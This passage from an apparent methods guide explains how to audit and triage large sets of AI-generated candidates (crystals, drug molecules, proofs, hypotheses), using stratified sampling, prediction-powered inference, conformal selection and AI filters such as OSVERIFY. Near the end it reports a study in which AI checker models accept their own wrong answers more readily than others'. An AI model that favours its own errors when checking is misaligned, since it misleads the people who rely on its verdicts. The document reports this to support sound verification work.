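Criticisms of the same paper also form families, because the same scientist usually judges all of them. Kim and colleagues calculated how often the best human reviewer's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. The result is 47.8%, plus or minus about 3 points, if all 1,139 verdicts are treated as independent, and 48.2%, plus or minus about 6, if each paper is treated as the unit. The second method gives every paper equal weight, which explains some of the difference, but the first margin is clearly too narrow.

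### Stratified sampling

If the auditor already knows something about the candidates, a better design is to sort them into groups, called strata, and sample each one. Suppose that a filter puts 20% of a large set in a promising group, where 60% of candidates are valid, and the rest in an unpromising group, where 5% are. The overall share is

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

A simple random sample of 400 would estimate this with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Taking 80 from the promising group and 320 from the other, in proportion to their sizes, reduces the margin to 2.9 points. A simple random sample would need about 625 candidates to match that. The margin shrinks because the number of promising candidates in the sample is no longer left to chance.

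The auditor must weight each group's result by that group's size in the full set, as in the calculation above. Pooling the verdicts without weights would give the wrong answer whenever the groups are not sampled in proportion to their sizes.

Concentrating checks on the promising group, as many people would prefer, helps find valid candidates but estimates the overall rate poorly. With 380 checks in the promising group and 20 in the other, the margin of error would be 7.7 points, about twice that of a plain random sample, because the 20 checks would have to represent four-fifths of the set.

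Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same danger in real data. They took sets of AI answers that people had already rated, hid the ratings, and compared ways of choosing which to reveal. Uneven sampling helped in some sets but increased the error in others, where an automatic scorer was confident about answers whose human ratings varied. The researchers recommend starting by grouping answers with similar scores and sampling from each group in proportion to its size.

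### Prediction-powered inference

Many large sets come with a cheap score for every candidate, such as a neural network's estimate of the chance that it is valid. The average score is precise because it covers the whole set, but it may be badly biased. Expert verdicts on a random sample are much less biased but few. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the second to correct the first:

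estimate = mean score of the whole set + mean of (expert verdict − score) in the sample

A verdict is 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. Suppose that the mean score is 0.30 and that experts check 200 random candidates. On average, their verdicts are 0.12 lower than the scores. The estimate is then

0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18

The margin depends on how much the differences between verdict and score vary. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the margin is

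1.96 × 0.2 / √200 ≈ 0.03

The uncertainty in the mean score adds almost nothing when the set is large. With the verdicts alone, the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.05

Reaching the smaller margin without the scores would take about 740 verdicts, so the scores save more than 500 expert checks.

The number of expert labels the method saves on real data varies. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on problems where they already knew the answers. One test asked whether certain chemical modifications are more common in the floppy regions of proteins, which they identified from the predictions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system. They needed 316 expert labels to detect the effect with the predictions and 799 without them. Estimating how many galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels instead of 449. For a question about gene activity, the number fell only from 900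 to 764. In every test, treating the predictions as if they were measurements produced an interval that missed the true value.

The method extends techniques that survey statisticians have used for decades and, like them, requires a random sample. The scoring system must also not have been trained on the verdicts used to correct it. Otherwise, it would look more accurate on the sample than on the rest of the set, and the correction would be too small.

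Poor scores can make the interval wider than it would be with the verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the scores. The weight falls towards zero when the scores are uninformative.

A single correction may also hide differences between types of candidate. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) calculate a separate correction for each stratum and expect this to help most when the scorer's accuracy varies between strata. For crystals, it might help to put fluorine-rich compounds in their own stratum, since their calculated energies are less reliable.

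An auditor who has already grouped the candidates by score may gain little from a further correction. When Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by score, the best version of the simple correction they tested reduced the mean squared error by a further 1% to 5%. A 5% reduction narrows the interval by less than 3%. Their data came from chatbots and question-answering systems, so the numbers may differ for crystals or molecules. Proportional sampling alone is also easier to explain and to do correctly.

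### Hand-picked examples

Hand-picked examples can make a set look much better or much worse than it is. In a database the size of GNoME, 1% is more than 3,800 entries, so critics could find that many bad ones even if 99% were valid, and developers could present that many good ones even if only 1% were. Individual entries such as Li₄MgGe₂S₇ and the absurd H₂O₁₁ therefore don't help estimate GNoME's error rate.

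One bad entry can be evidence against many others if they share the cause of its fault. Cheetham and Seshadri discuss TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, which is new only if its three similar rare earths occupy separate positions. The doubt about whether they do applies to every entry that depends on such a separation.

An auditor who finds a fault like this should describe the feature behind it precisely enough for a computer to search for. The search then gives an exact count of the entries with that feature, as it did for the radioactive elements. Some of these matches may not have the fault, so the auditor should check a random sample of them. If all 60 matches in a sample are faulty, the rule of three implies that at least 95% of all the matches are.

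Other faults are harder to extrapolate to the whole set. Cheetham and Seshadri also mention K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, which is almost identical to a known compound with phosphorus in place of arsenic. Arsenic compounds often have a phosphorus counterpart like this, but someone would have to look up each one before calling it a copy.

### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on its findings. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, far more than a reader could retrace. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe an audit in which expert scientists marked each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The counts below are the ones that fit the paper's percentages, and the exact intervals assume that the statements are independent.

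| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 73–94% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 63–94% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 33–80% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 70–87% |

Much of the design was good. The instructions for one of the reports describe the statements as a random sample. The experts could not use the code or papers Kosmos cited. They had to repeat the data analysis with their own code, which they submitted, and find their own sources for statements about the literature. This is a much stronger test than asking whether a statement sounds plausible.

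The choice of reports was weaker. Mitchener and colleagues call the three "representative" but do not describe choosing them at random, so the results apply to those three reports and perhaps not to Kosmos in general. Statements within a report also tend to share faults. An expert found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look strong. Any other statement that relied on the same analysis would probably be wrong too. With 34 statements per report and a correlation of just 0.1 between errors in the same report, the 102 statements would provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the margin of error for the overall figure would be about 16 percentage points.

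The instructions also told the experts that they were judging an AI system, which may have made some harsher and others more generous. They could answer "unsure" at first, but if that was because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it or added information and asked for a definite verdict. The clarified statement was easier to judge than the one a reader of the report would see. A fairer summary would have included the number of unclear statements.

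Mitchener and colleagues report no second judge and no interval. Without a second judge, the audit may have understated Kosmos's accuracy, because when most statements are right, most of the experts' mistakes are rejections of correct statements. With the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 used earlier, the Rogan-Gladen formula would raise the accuracy estimate from 79.4% to about 88%.

The accuracy rate for interpretations is the most important result and the least certain, since it is based on 19 statements. It may also be too high, because the experts had to assume that the background they received was correct and judge only whether the interpretation followed from it. If about one in seven of the underlying analyses was wrong, as in the data-analysis row, the share of interpretations that were entirely right could be nearer half. Someone deciding whether to act on a Kosmos report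 needs to know how often its conclusions are right, but the paper's headline figure of 79.4% combines interpretations with reproducible calculations.

The same number of verdicts would have been more informative if the experts had checked two or three statements in each of about 40 randomly chosen reports. But that audit would have taken more work, because they would have had to learn 40 datasets instead of three.

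## Choosing which candidates to test when few can be tested

An audit might show that 2% of a large set of candidates is valid, but not which ones a laboratory should test. Researchers call this choice triage. Each candidate has a filter score, a cost to test and a value if it proves valid, and the budget may cover tests of a few hundred candidates out of millions.

*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign that went through the whole process. The researchers pooled computed crystals from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria, and trained a model to predict which ones a laboratory could make.

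| Stage | Crystals left |
|---|---|
| Computed crystals in the three databases | 4.4 million |
| Highest predicted chance of synthesis, no platinum-group metals | about 15,000 |
| Oxides only, nothing toxic | about 500 |
| Apparently not yet made, and chemically plausible | 80 |
| Attempted | 24 |
| Characterised by XRD | 16 |
| Target made | 7 |

The experiments took three days. Prein and colleagues report a success rate of 44% (7 of 16 samples). Another eight samples stuck to their crucibles and nobody could analyse them, so the success rate across all 24 attempts was 29%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the 44% rate runs from about 20% to 70%.

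### Removing duplicates and impossible candidates

Testing a known compound is a waste however high it scores, so researchers should remove known compounds and duplicates first. Prein and colleagues used a language model with web search to judge whether anyone had already made each of the 500 finalists. An expert then removed formulas so simple that chemists had probably already explored them, and compounds whose metals would need unrealistic charges in a furnace containing oxygen.

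The selection still included several known compounds. Nine of the 16 powders contained the target or another crystal form of the same compound. For six of these nine, the databases already held a similar or nearly identical experimental structure. The Materials Project had wrongly labelled three of the six as theoretical. Prein and colleagues count one completely novel compound and one previously unreported structure among their seven successes.

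Combining two filters with different faults makes it easier to remove impossible candidates. In preliminary work, the team chose nine candidates with a model that used only the chemical formula, and made none of them. Most were unrealistic forms of well-known compounds. A model that used only the structure avoided that fault but gave high scores to candidates with implausible chemistry, such as AsH₄F₇. The final ranking averaged each crystal's position in the two lists, so a crystal needed a good score from both models to rank highly.

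Filtering also rejects some valid candidates. At its best cutoff, the combined model accepted 82% of the compounds that chemists had made and wrongly rejected the other 18%. Its precision was 76%, compared with 53% for a rule that accepts anything within 0.05 electronvolts per atom of the convex hull. Both precision figures are probably too low, because some of the compounds labelled as unmade could be made.

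### Ranking by value and cost

For the candidates that remain, a sensible ranking is by expected value per unit of cost:

priority = *p* × *V* / *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the candidate is valid, *V* is its value if it is, and *c* is the time or money the test takes. Suppose one crystal has a 30% chance of being valid, would be worth 10 points and takes a day to test. Its priority is 3 points a day. A second crystal has a 10% chance, would be worth 100 points and takes five days, so its priority is 2 points a day. If a better recipe cut the second test to two days, that crystal's priority would rise to 5 and it should go first.

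The formula needs a probability, but many filters supply only a ranking. A laboratory can convert the ranking to probabilities by testing candidates at several points in it and recording how many succeed at each.

Ranking candidates by probability alone, without *V*, tends to favour those of little value. The easiest crystals to make, for example, are often those that resemble something chemists have already made. When Prein and colleagues ranked crystals by how likely it was that they could be made, most of their successes had the same structure as a known compound.

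The resources needed to test a candidate also depend on which others are in the batch. The team chose its 24 crystals from the 80 finalists partly because their recipes were similar, so 12 could share each furnace run. A slightly less promising candidate can be the better choice if it fits into a run that is already planned.

### Spreading tests across families

The top of a ranking often contains many versions of the same idea. Suppose that a laboratory tests ten candidates, each with a 30% chance of being valid. The expected number of finds is three, whether or not the candidates are related. If they are independent, the chance of finding nothing is

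0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

If all ten candidates belong to one family that is either entirely valid or entirely invalid, the chance of finding nothing is 70%. Ten discoveries from one family are also usually worth less than ten unrelated ones, since a chemist who has one member can often guess the rest.

Drug researchers choose which molecules to test by grouping similar ones and testing a few from each group. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, looked for molecules that bind to CB2, a receptor involved in pain and inflammation. In their largest search, 75,003 molecules passed the filters and fell into 4,839 groups. The researchers inspected these groups and ordered 327 molecules, but the suppliers could make only 290. The researchers had excluded anything that closely resembled a known cannabinoid, so that a hit would be new as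 well as active.

### Keeping some tests for random picks

Suppose that a laboratory can run 500 tests, that 30% of its top-ranked candidates are valid, and that the base rate is 2%. Using every test on top-ranked candidates gives

500 × 0.30 = 150 expected finds

Giving 50 of the tests to candidates drawn at random from the whole set gives

450 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.02 = 136 expected finds

The random picks reduce the number of finds by about 14, or 9%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the laboratory would drop its 50 lowest-ranked original picks.

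In return, the laboratory gets an unbiased estimate of the base rate, which the other 450 tests can't provide because the filter selected them. The laboratory can then work out how many valid candidates the filter is missing. In a set of 100,000, a 2% base rate means 2,000 valid candidates, most of them outside the top of the ranking.

Fifty random tests give only a rough estimate of the base rate, however. On average they would find one valid candidate, and there is a 36% chance that they would find none. A single round is mainly useful for detecting a serious failure of the filter. If ten of the 50 were valid, the base rate would be near 20%, and a filter with 30% precision would add little. The estimate improves if the laboratory repeats the random tests on the same set. After ten rounds, 10 valid candidates in 500 random tests would give an interval of about 1% to 3.6%.

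Tax authorities face the same choice. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured the trade-off using past US audits of randomly sampled tax returns, so the result of auditing each return was already known. Each selection rule picked 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random choice. But a model trained on those returns misjudged the average underpayment by 16.4%. When the rule chose a tenth of its 600 returns at random, the error fell to 6.1% and the amount recovered was $41.3 million.

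A more efficient design gives every candidate a known chance of selection, with higher chances for the promising ones. The analyst then weights each result by one divided by that chance, so a tax return with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. Henderson and colleagues' version recovered $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%, though individual estimates varied widely. Purely random choice recovered much less, but the differences in revenue between the other rules were within the margin of error.

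Testing candidates from several levels of the ranking has worked in drug discovery too. *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, a 2019 study, tested 549 molecules against a dopamine receptor. The share that bound fell almost steadily as the computed score worsened. From that relationship, the researchers estimated that 453,000 of the 138 million molecules in their library would bind.

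### Why the best scores disappoint

A candidate's score combines its true quality with some error. Candidates reach the top of a long list partly because they are good and partly because their errors were favourable. *SumVg*, a paper on genetic studies, describes the most extreme results as partly "lucky". Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs even when the scores are unbiased across the whole list.

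If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the expected true value of a candidate with a given score is

expected value = mean + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (score − mean)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true values and *σ* is that of the errors. The correction pulls each score towards the mean, so it is called shrinkage. Suppose that a set of crystals has an average bulk modulus of 150 GPa, with *τ* = 20 and *σ* = 20. The fraction in brackets is 400/800, or 0.5. A crystal with a predicted value of 230 should then turn out, on average, to have

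150 + 0.5 × (230 − 150) = 190 GPa

When all the errors are equally large, shrinkage lowers expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some predictions are less reliable than others. If the error for the 230 GPa crystal had a standard deviation of 40, its expected value would be 166. A crystal with a predicted value of 200 and an error of 10 would have an expected value of 190, so it should be tested first.

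True values often don't follow a bell curve. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* gives a more general correction, Tweedie's formula. For scores *z* with an error of standard deviation 1,

expected value = *z* + slope of log *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the distribution of all the scores. At the top of a list, high scores become rarer as *z* rises, so the slope is negative and the estimate falls. The formula needs no information about the distribution of true values, and for bell curves it gives the same answer as the formula above.

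Shrinkage can remove most of the exaggeration. In simulated clinical trials, *Meta-analysis with a single study* found that statistically significant results overstated the size of the effect by 0.21 on average. After shrinkage, the average error was −0.01.

These formulas don't correct for candidates that score well because of a fault in the scoring program. Such candidates are rare, but they collect at the very top of the list. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) report in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* that, in their experience, the best hit rates come from around the top 1 in 100,000 molecules, while artefacts start to appear above the top 1 in a million. Picking from a band near the top is therefore safer than picking only the highest-scoring candidates.

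### Conformal selection

A laboratory may want to limit how many of its picks are false. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) show why a model's stated confidence is a poor guide. They took a set of molecules of which only 3% were active against HIV, calibrated a model so that its predictions covered the right answer 90% of the time, and picked every molecule it predicted to be active. About 80% of the picks were false. When they raised the coverage to 99%, more than 35% were still false, because the guarantee was an average over all the molecules and the errors were concentrated among the few picks.

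Conformal selection limits the expected share of false finds among the candidates it picks. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidates with known results and 10,000 new ones, and will accept 30% false finds among its picks. When each result is simply valid or invalid, the method works as follows.

1. A model trained on other data scores all 11,000 candidates.
2. For each new candidate, the laboratory counts the known invalid candidates with a higher score, and calculates *p* = (1 + count) / 1,001.
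3. It finds the largest number *k* for which at least *k* new candidates have a *p* of no more than 0.30 × *k* / 10,000.
4. It selects the candidates that meet that limit.

If two known invalid candidates score higher than a new one, the new candidate's *p* is 3/1,001, or just under 0.003. The limit for *k* = 100 is 0.003, so if 100 new candidates do at least this well, the laboratory can select all of them. About 3 in every 1,000 invalid candidates would score this high, so 10,000 would include about 30, which is 30% of the 100 selected.

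The laboratory can't fix the size of the list in advance. If the list is longer than the budget allows, testing a random part of it keeps the expected share of false finds the same. The limit on that share applies on average over many uses, so a particular batch can exceed it. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to candidates that must meet several conditions, which would suit a search for molecules that are both potent and safe.

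*ACS* (2025), a paper on an interactive version of the method, states that the guarantee holds only if the known and new candidates are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that if someone shuffled the two groups together, nothing about a candidate would reveal which group it came from. This assumption fails when a generator proposes candidates unlike those people have tested before.

Computed crystals seem to differ in structure from measured ones. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, sorted 167,500 measured crystals into groups with similar structures. They checked whether other crystals fell inside the groups that existed by 2010. Of the crystals that chemists reported later, 60.6% did, compared with 36.4% of a sample from DeepMind's GNoME list and 35.8% of the theoretical crystals in the Materials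 Project. None of the 5,000 GNoME crystals in the sample shared a formula with any measured crystal reported since 1980. DeepMind has not fully described how it chose that public sample, so the result may not apply to the whole list. Still, a laboratory that calibrated its selection method on measured crystals and then used it on GNoME could get many more false finds than it planned for, and the method would not flag the problem.

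The best remedy is to calibrate on a random sample of the same list, and the reserved random tests can also serve as that sample. But fifty tests are too few, because the lowest possible *p* would be 1/51, or about 0.02. With 10,000 new candidates, the laboratory would then have to select at least 654 to meet the 30% limit. At a base rate of 2%, only about 200 of the 10,000 are valid, so the method would usually select nothing.

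### Hit rates in virtual drug screens

Drug discovery has the best data on what happens when researchers test the top candidates from a very long list. In a virtual screen, a docking program tries each molecule in many positions in a protein's pocket and scores the fit. The molecules come from libraries made up mostly of compounds that a supplier could make on request.

One group has repeatedly screened molecules against AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a library of 99 million molecules with one of 1.7 billion, and Mailhot and colleagues later used one of 13.2 billion. The table gives the results of these screens and those of Rachman and colleagues for CB2. The counts for the first two AmpC screens come from the blogger medchemash's summary in *Virtual screening. Validated*.

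| Target | Molecules in library | Tested | Active | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpC | 99 million | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| AmpC | 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 | 22% |
| AmpC | 13.2 billion | 241 | 106 | 44% |
| CB2 | 7 million | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| CB2 | 1.6 billion | 151 | at least 16 | at least 11% |
| CB2 | 2.6 billion | 290 | 49 | 17% |

The second AmpC screen tested 1,521 molecules in all, and the table counts those with scores in the top 1%.

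For AmpC, the hit rate doubled with each larger library. The first doubling is uncertain, because 5 hits in 44 tests give an interval of about 4% to 25%, which includes the later 22%. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred tests. Medchemash suggests testing at least 100 molecules. Small batches are even less informative when hit rates are lower. *CACHE Challenge #1*, an entry in a drug-discovery contest, describes one search method that produced no hits in 24 tests. Another method had a hit rate of about 3.4%, at which 24 tests would produce no hits about 45% of the time.

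The evidence for increasing the library from 1.7 billion to 13.2 billion molecules is stronger. Mailhot and colleagues tested 187 high-scoring molecules from each library and found 27 strong AmpC inhibitors in the larger one and 11 in the smaller. But this group knows AmpC unusually well, and the results for CB2 are less clear. The overall hit rate for CB2 hardly changed between the smallest and largest libraries, although the best molecules from the largest bound at least 14 times more strongly.

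A hit rate, like a stability percentage, also depends on the cutoff used. In the AmpC figures, a hit is any molecule with an inhibition constant below 400 micromolar, a cutoff that includes weak inhibitors (lower values mean stronger inhibition). Of the 241 molecules in the latest screen, 44% passed at that cutoff, 21% at 40 micromolar and 10% at 10 micromolar.

A larger library can also contain more artefacts. It can still help, but only if the laboratory removes them and tests enough molecules to measure the result. *Identification of potent high-affinity secondary nucleation inhibitors of Aβ42 aggregation*, a study of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, reports a hit rate of 54% from a search of 539 million molecules, whereas an earlier search of 1.9 million had found nothing. This result contradicts a widespread belief, which the paper describes, that the extra artefacts in larger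 libraries lower hit rates for difficult targets.

### Likely winners or uncertain candidates

A laboratory that tests in several rounds can use active learning, as GNoME's developers did with DFT, so that the results of each batch improve the choice of the next. Researchers disagree about what a batch should contain. A greedy rule picks the candidates with the highest predictions. Other rules favour candidates whose predictions are uncertain, because those results should teach the model more. A common compromise ranks candidates by

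predicted value + *κ* × uncertainty

Suppose one candidate has a predicted chance of success of 30%, give or take 5 points, and another has 20%, give or take 20. With *κ* = 0, the rule is greedy and picks the first. With *κ* = 1, the totals are 30 + 5 = 35 and 20 + 20 = 40, so it picks the second.

Greedy rules have done surprisingly well. *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* reports a search that found 89.3% of the 50,000 best-scoring molecules in a library of 99 million while docking only a small fraction of them. The approach worked even with greedy picks. In Henderson and colleagues' tax data, the greedy rule recovered slightly more money than rules that favoured uncertain returns. Those rules chose more people with high incomes, whose underpayments were hard to predict, but recovered no more from them. Some uncertainty comes from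 noise that further tests can't reduce, so choosing candidates for that uncertainty wastes tests.

The argument for testing uncertain candidates is that a greedy search can get stuck. Prein and colleagues suspect that they made so many familiar structures partly because they selected candidates greedily. Avestimehr and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that a generator retrained only on its accepted finds can keep producing candidates like the early ones and never reach other valid candidates. Pulling the generator back towards its original range at each round prevents this. They also show that errors in the test matter more as the easy finds run out, just as experts' mistakes matter more in an audit when few candidates are valid.

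Whether to test likely winners or uncertain candidates depends largely on how many tests remain. Suppose a laboratory moves 50 tests from likely winners, 30% of which are valid, to uncertain candidates, 10% of which are valid. It can expect to find ten fewer valid candidates in this round. If it has 500 tests left in later rounds, the new information must raise the share that find a valid candidate by 2 percentage points to make up the loss. With 5,000 tests left, an increase of 0.2 points is enough. In the last round, the laboratory should test the likely winners because no later tests can benefit from the information.

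The choice also depends on the purpose of the search. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a laboratory that wants a high success rate should start with crystals that have a known formula and a structure close to known ones. About 7% of the theoretical crystals in the Materials Project meet both conditions, but none in the GNoME sample do. A laboratory looking for a new kind of behaviour may have to test crystals further from known chemistry and accept more failures. Nobody has measured how the success rate changes with that distance, so the number of extra failures to expect is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring this by having an automated laboratory attempt crystals at a range of distances and record every failure.

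## Using automated checkers before experts look

Triage ranks candidates, and someone then decides how far down the list to test. Many filters also discard candidates before an expert sees them. For proofs and hypotheses, the filter is now often an AI model that reads each candidate and accepts or rejects it. When valid candidates are rare, a useful filter must reject most invalid ones and keep almost all valid ones. Someone who looks only at a single accuracy figure can miss a failure at either task.

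### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidates are valid, and a filter correctly judges 95% of the valid ones and 95% of the invalid ones.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| In the set | 100 | 9,900 |
| Passed to experts | 95 | 495 |
| Rejected | 5 | 9,405 |

Experts receive about five invalid candidates for each valid one, so the filter's precision is only 16%. A filter that rejected every candidate would be 99% accurate, but it would miss all the valid ones.

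Filters for crystals have the same problem. Riebesell and colleagues tested 13 models on 215,488 computed crystals, about 15% of which were stable. One model, CHGNet, classified 85.1% of the crystals correctly, while calling every crystal unstable would have scored 84.7%. CHGNet is far more useful than this small difference suggests, because it found 76% of the stable crystals. However, its precision, the share of crystals it called stable that were stable, was only 51%. The best model had an accuracy of 94% and a precision of 77%. If its error rates stayed the same in a set where 1% of the crystals were stable, its precision would fall to about 16%.

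Better energy predictions don't always make a better filter. Many crystals lie so close to the convex hull that a small error puts them on the wrong side. One model in the test had a smaller average energy error than the model it was based on (0.113 against 0.138 electronvolts per atom) but a lower precision (39% against 44%).

### Counting expert reviews

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, treat the two kinds of error separately. They cap the share of valid solutions that a filter may discard, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that cap. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced this approach in 1933. The experts' workload is then

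reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR)]

Here *p* is the base rate. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid solutions the filter rejects. FNR, the false negative rate (or false-rejection rate), is the share of valid solutions it discards. The 1 is the review of the valid solution itself, and the rest is the number of invalid solutions experts read for each valid one they receive.

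With a base rate of 1% and no filter, TNR and FNR are both zero, and the formula gives

1 + 0.99 / 0.01 = 100 reviews

A filter that rejects 58% of invalid solutions and 5% of valid ones reduces this to

1 + (0.99 × 0.42) / (0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 45 reviews

To get down to five reviews with the same false-rejection rate, the filter would have to reject about 96% of invalid solutions.

The formula barely penalises lost discoveries. If a filter discarded half of the valid solutions and 99% of the invalid ones, experts would need only three reviews per valid solution found. The cap has to come first because that result looks excellent unless someone also reports the false-rejection rate.

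### How OSVERIFY works

OSVERIFY, Nie and colleagues' filter for mathematical solutions, is based on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof.

1. A language model splits the solution into two consecutive parts and then splits each part again, unless it is too short to divide. Counting the whole solution, this gives up to seven pieces.
2. The model examines each piece, with the full solution in view, and lists possible errors. For each one, it identifies the claim at fault and explains why the error would defeat the proof.
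3. A second step, the validator, takes one proposed error at a time and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. A substantial error is real and invalidates the solution. The validator repeats this judgement 16 times.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error received. The filter rejects the solution if the score reaches a set threshold.

Suppose the model proposes three errors in a proof, and the validator, voting 16 times on each, calls them substantial 1, 4 and 15 times. The score is 15/16, the highest share rather than the average, because one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof. False alarms in the second step do little harm as long as the validator dismisses them.

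Whether a flaw is fatal depends on the standard. For the research-level test, Nie and colleagues instructed the validator to accept an expert's sketch with missing details if its approach was coherent. For one set of competition problems, the same kind of omission could be grounds for rejection.

The research-level test used 94 solutions to problems from First Proof, 59 of which people had judged invalid and 35 valid. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's own ability. With false rejections capped at 5%, OSVERIFY rejected 58.0% of the invalid proofs. Voting, which asks the same model 16 times whether the whole proof is correct, rejected 35.9%, and increasing the number of votes to 64 made no difference. If only 1% of proofs were valid, experts would have to review about 45 proofs for each valid one they found after OSVERIFY, compared with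 68 after voting. Training the validator on examples of real and false objections raised OSVERIFY's rejection rate for invalid proofs to 62.3%.

These results cover only mathematics, where the text of a proof usually contains what a reader needs to find the error. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the result, which tends to make a filter look better than it is. With 35 valid proofs, a 5% cap allows at most one false rejection. The exact 95% confidence interval for one rejection in 35 is about 0.1% to 15%, so the filter might discard three times as many valid research proofs as the cap allows.

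A separate check on competition problems is more reassuring. Nie and colleagues set the threshold using 100 other correct solutions, then applied it to the test set. OSVERIFY rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions (78%) and 2 of 50 valid ones (4%). Voting rejected none, because at least two of the 100 correct solutions had received 16 out of 16 votes against them, so no threshold could keep false rejections low enough. The researchers did not report a similar check for research-level proofs.

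### Mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues used OSVERIFY, this time with the strongest commercial models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

This is good evidence that OSVERIFY can find errors that the developer's own models missed. It is weaker evidence for using OSVERIFY as a filter, because discarding every paper with a confirmed mistake would have removed 11 papers whose main results were sound. Nie and colleagues don't report how many of the proposed mistakes experts dismissed, or how they picked the papers. We therefore can't use the result to estimate how often such preprints contain mistakes, or how much time experts would spend on false alarms.

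### When scientists and AI judges disagree

AI judges look much less reliable when they assess hypotheses. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some from chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted the scientific puzzle and background from each preprint, leaving out the authors' hypotheses, and 26 language models proposed their own. Each author received five of these AI-generated hypotheses to rate. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the idea.

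The researchers then gave three AI judges the same instructions and scale. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The AI judges gave most hypotheses similar scores, a little above the middle of the scale, so the scores were little help in choosing between them. In a test with 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, existing automated methods did about as well as chance at picking the one that the scientist had rated as more novel.

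A model can learn some of what the scientists valued. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the ratings, and it then picked the more novel biology hypothesis 69% of the time and the more probable one 67% of the time. On a different task, human reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two conference papers was better.

The scientists' ratings are opinions, not experimental results, and the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, so an AI judge that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right. The three judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But a laboratory that lets an AI judge discard hypotheses needs evidence that the judge's verdicts are right, and this study provides none.

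### When the generator and checker share errors

A checker's approval means little if the checker makes the same mistakes as the generator, which can easily happen when both have learned from similar data. GNoME's neural network was trained on DFT results, and DFT then checked its selections, so the 80% discovery rate could not reveal the false ordering that DFT tends to favour.

In the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, suppose that a fifth of the 9,900 invalid ones contain a mistake that the checker shares and therefore always accepts. It still catches 95% of the rest. The number of invalid candidates that reach the experts is then

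1,980 + 0.05 × 7,920 = 2,376

That is 25 for each valid one instead of five, and running the same checker again would not remove the 1,980.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether AI models are more likely to accept their own errors, using questions about medical images. Each model checked wrong answers from itself and from other models, without being told which model had written them. Even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, models still tended to accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

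Using a different company's model as the checker may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked groups of AI judges which of two answers was better and measured the correlation between the judges' errors. The formula used earlier for near-duplicate candidates converts that correlation into an equivalent number of independent judgements. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to small models that estimate quantities.

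| Source of the judgements | Judgements combined | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each used with two different prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
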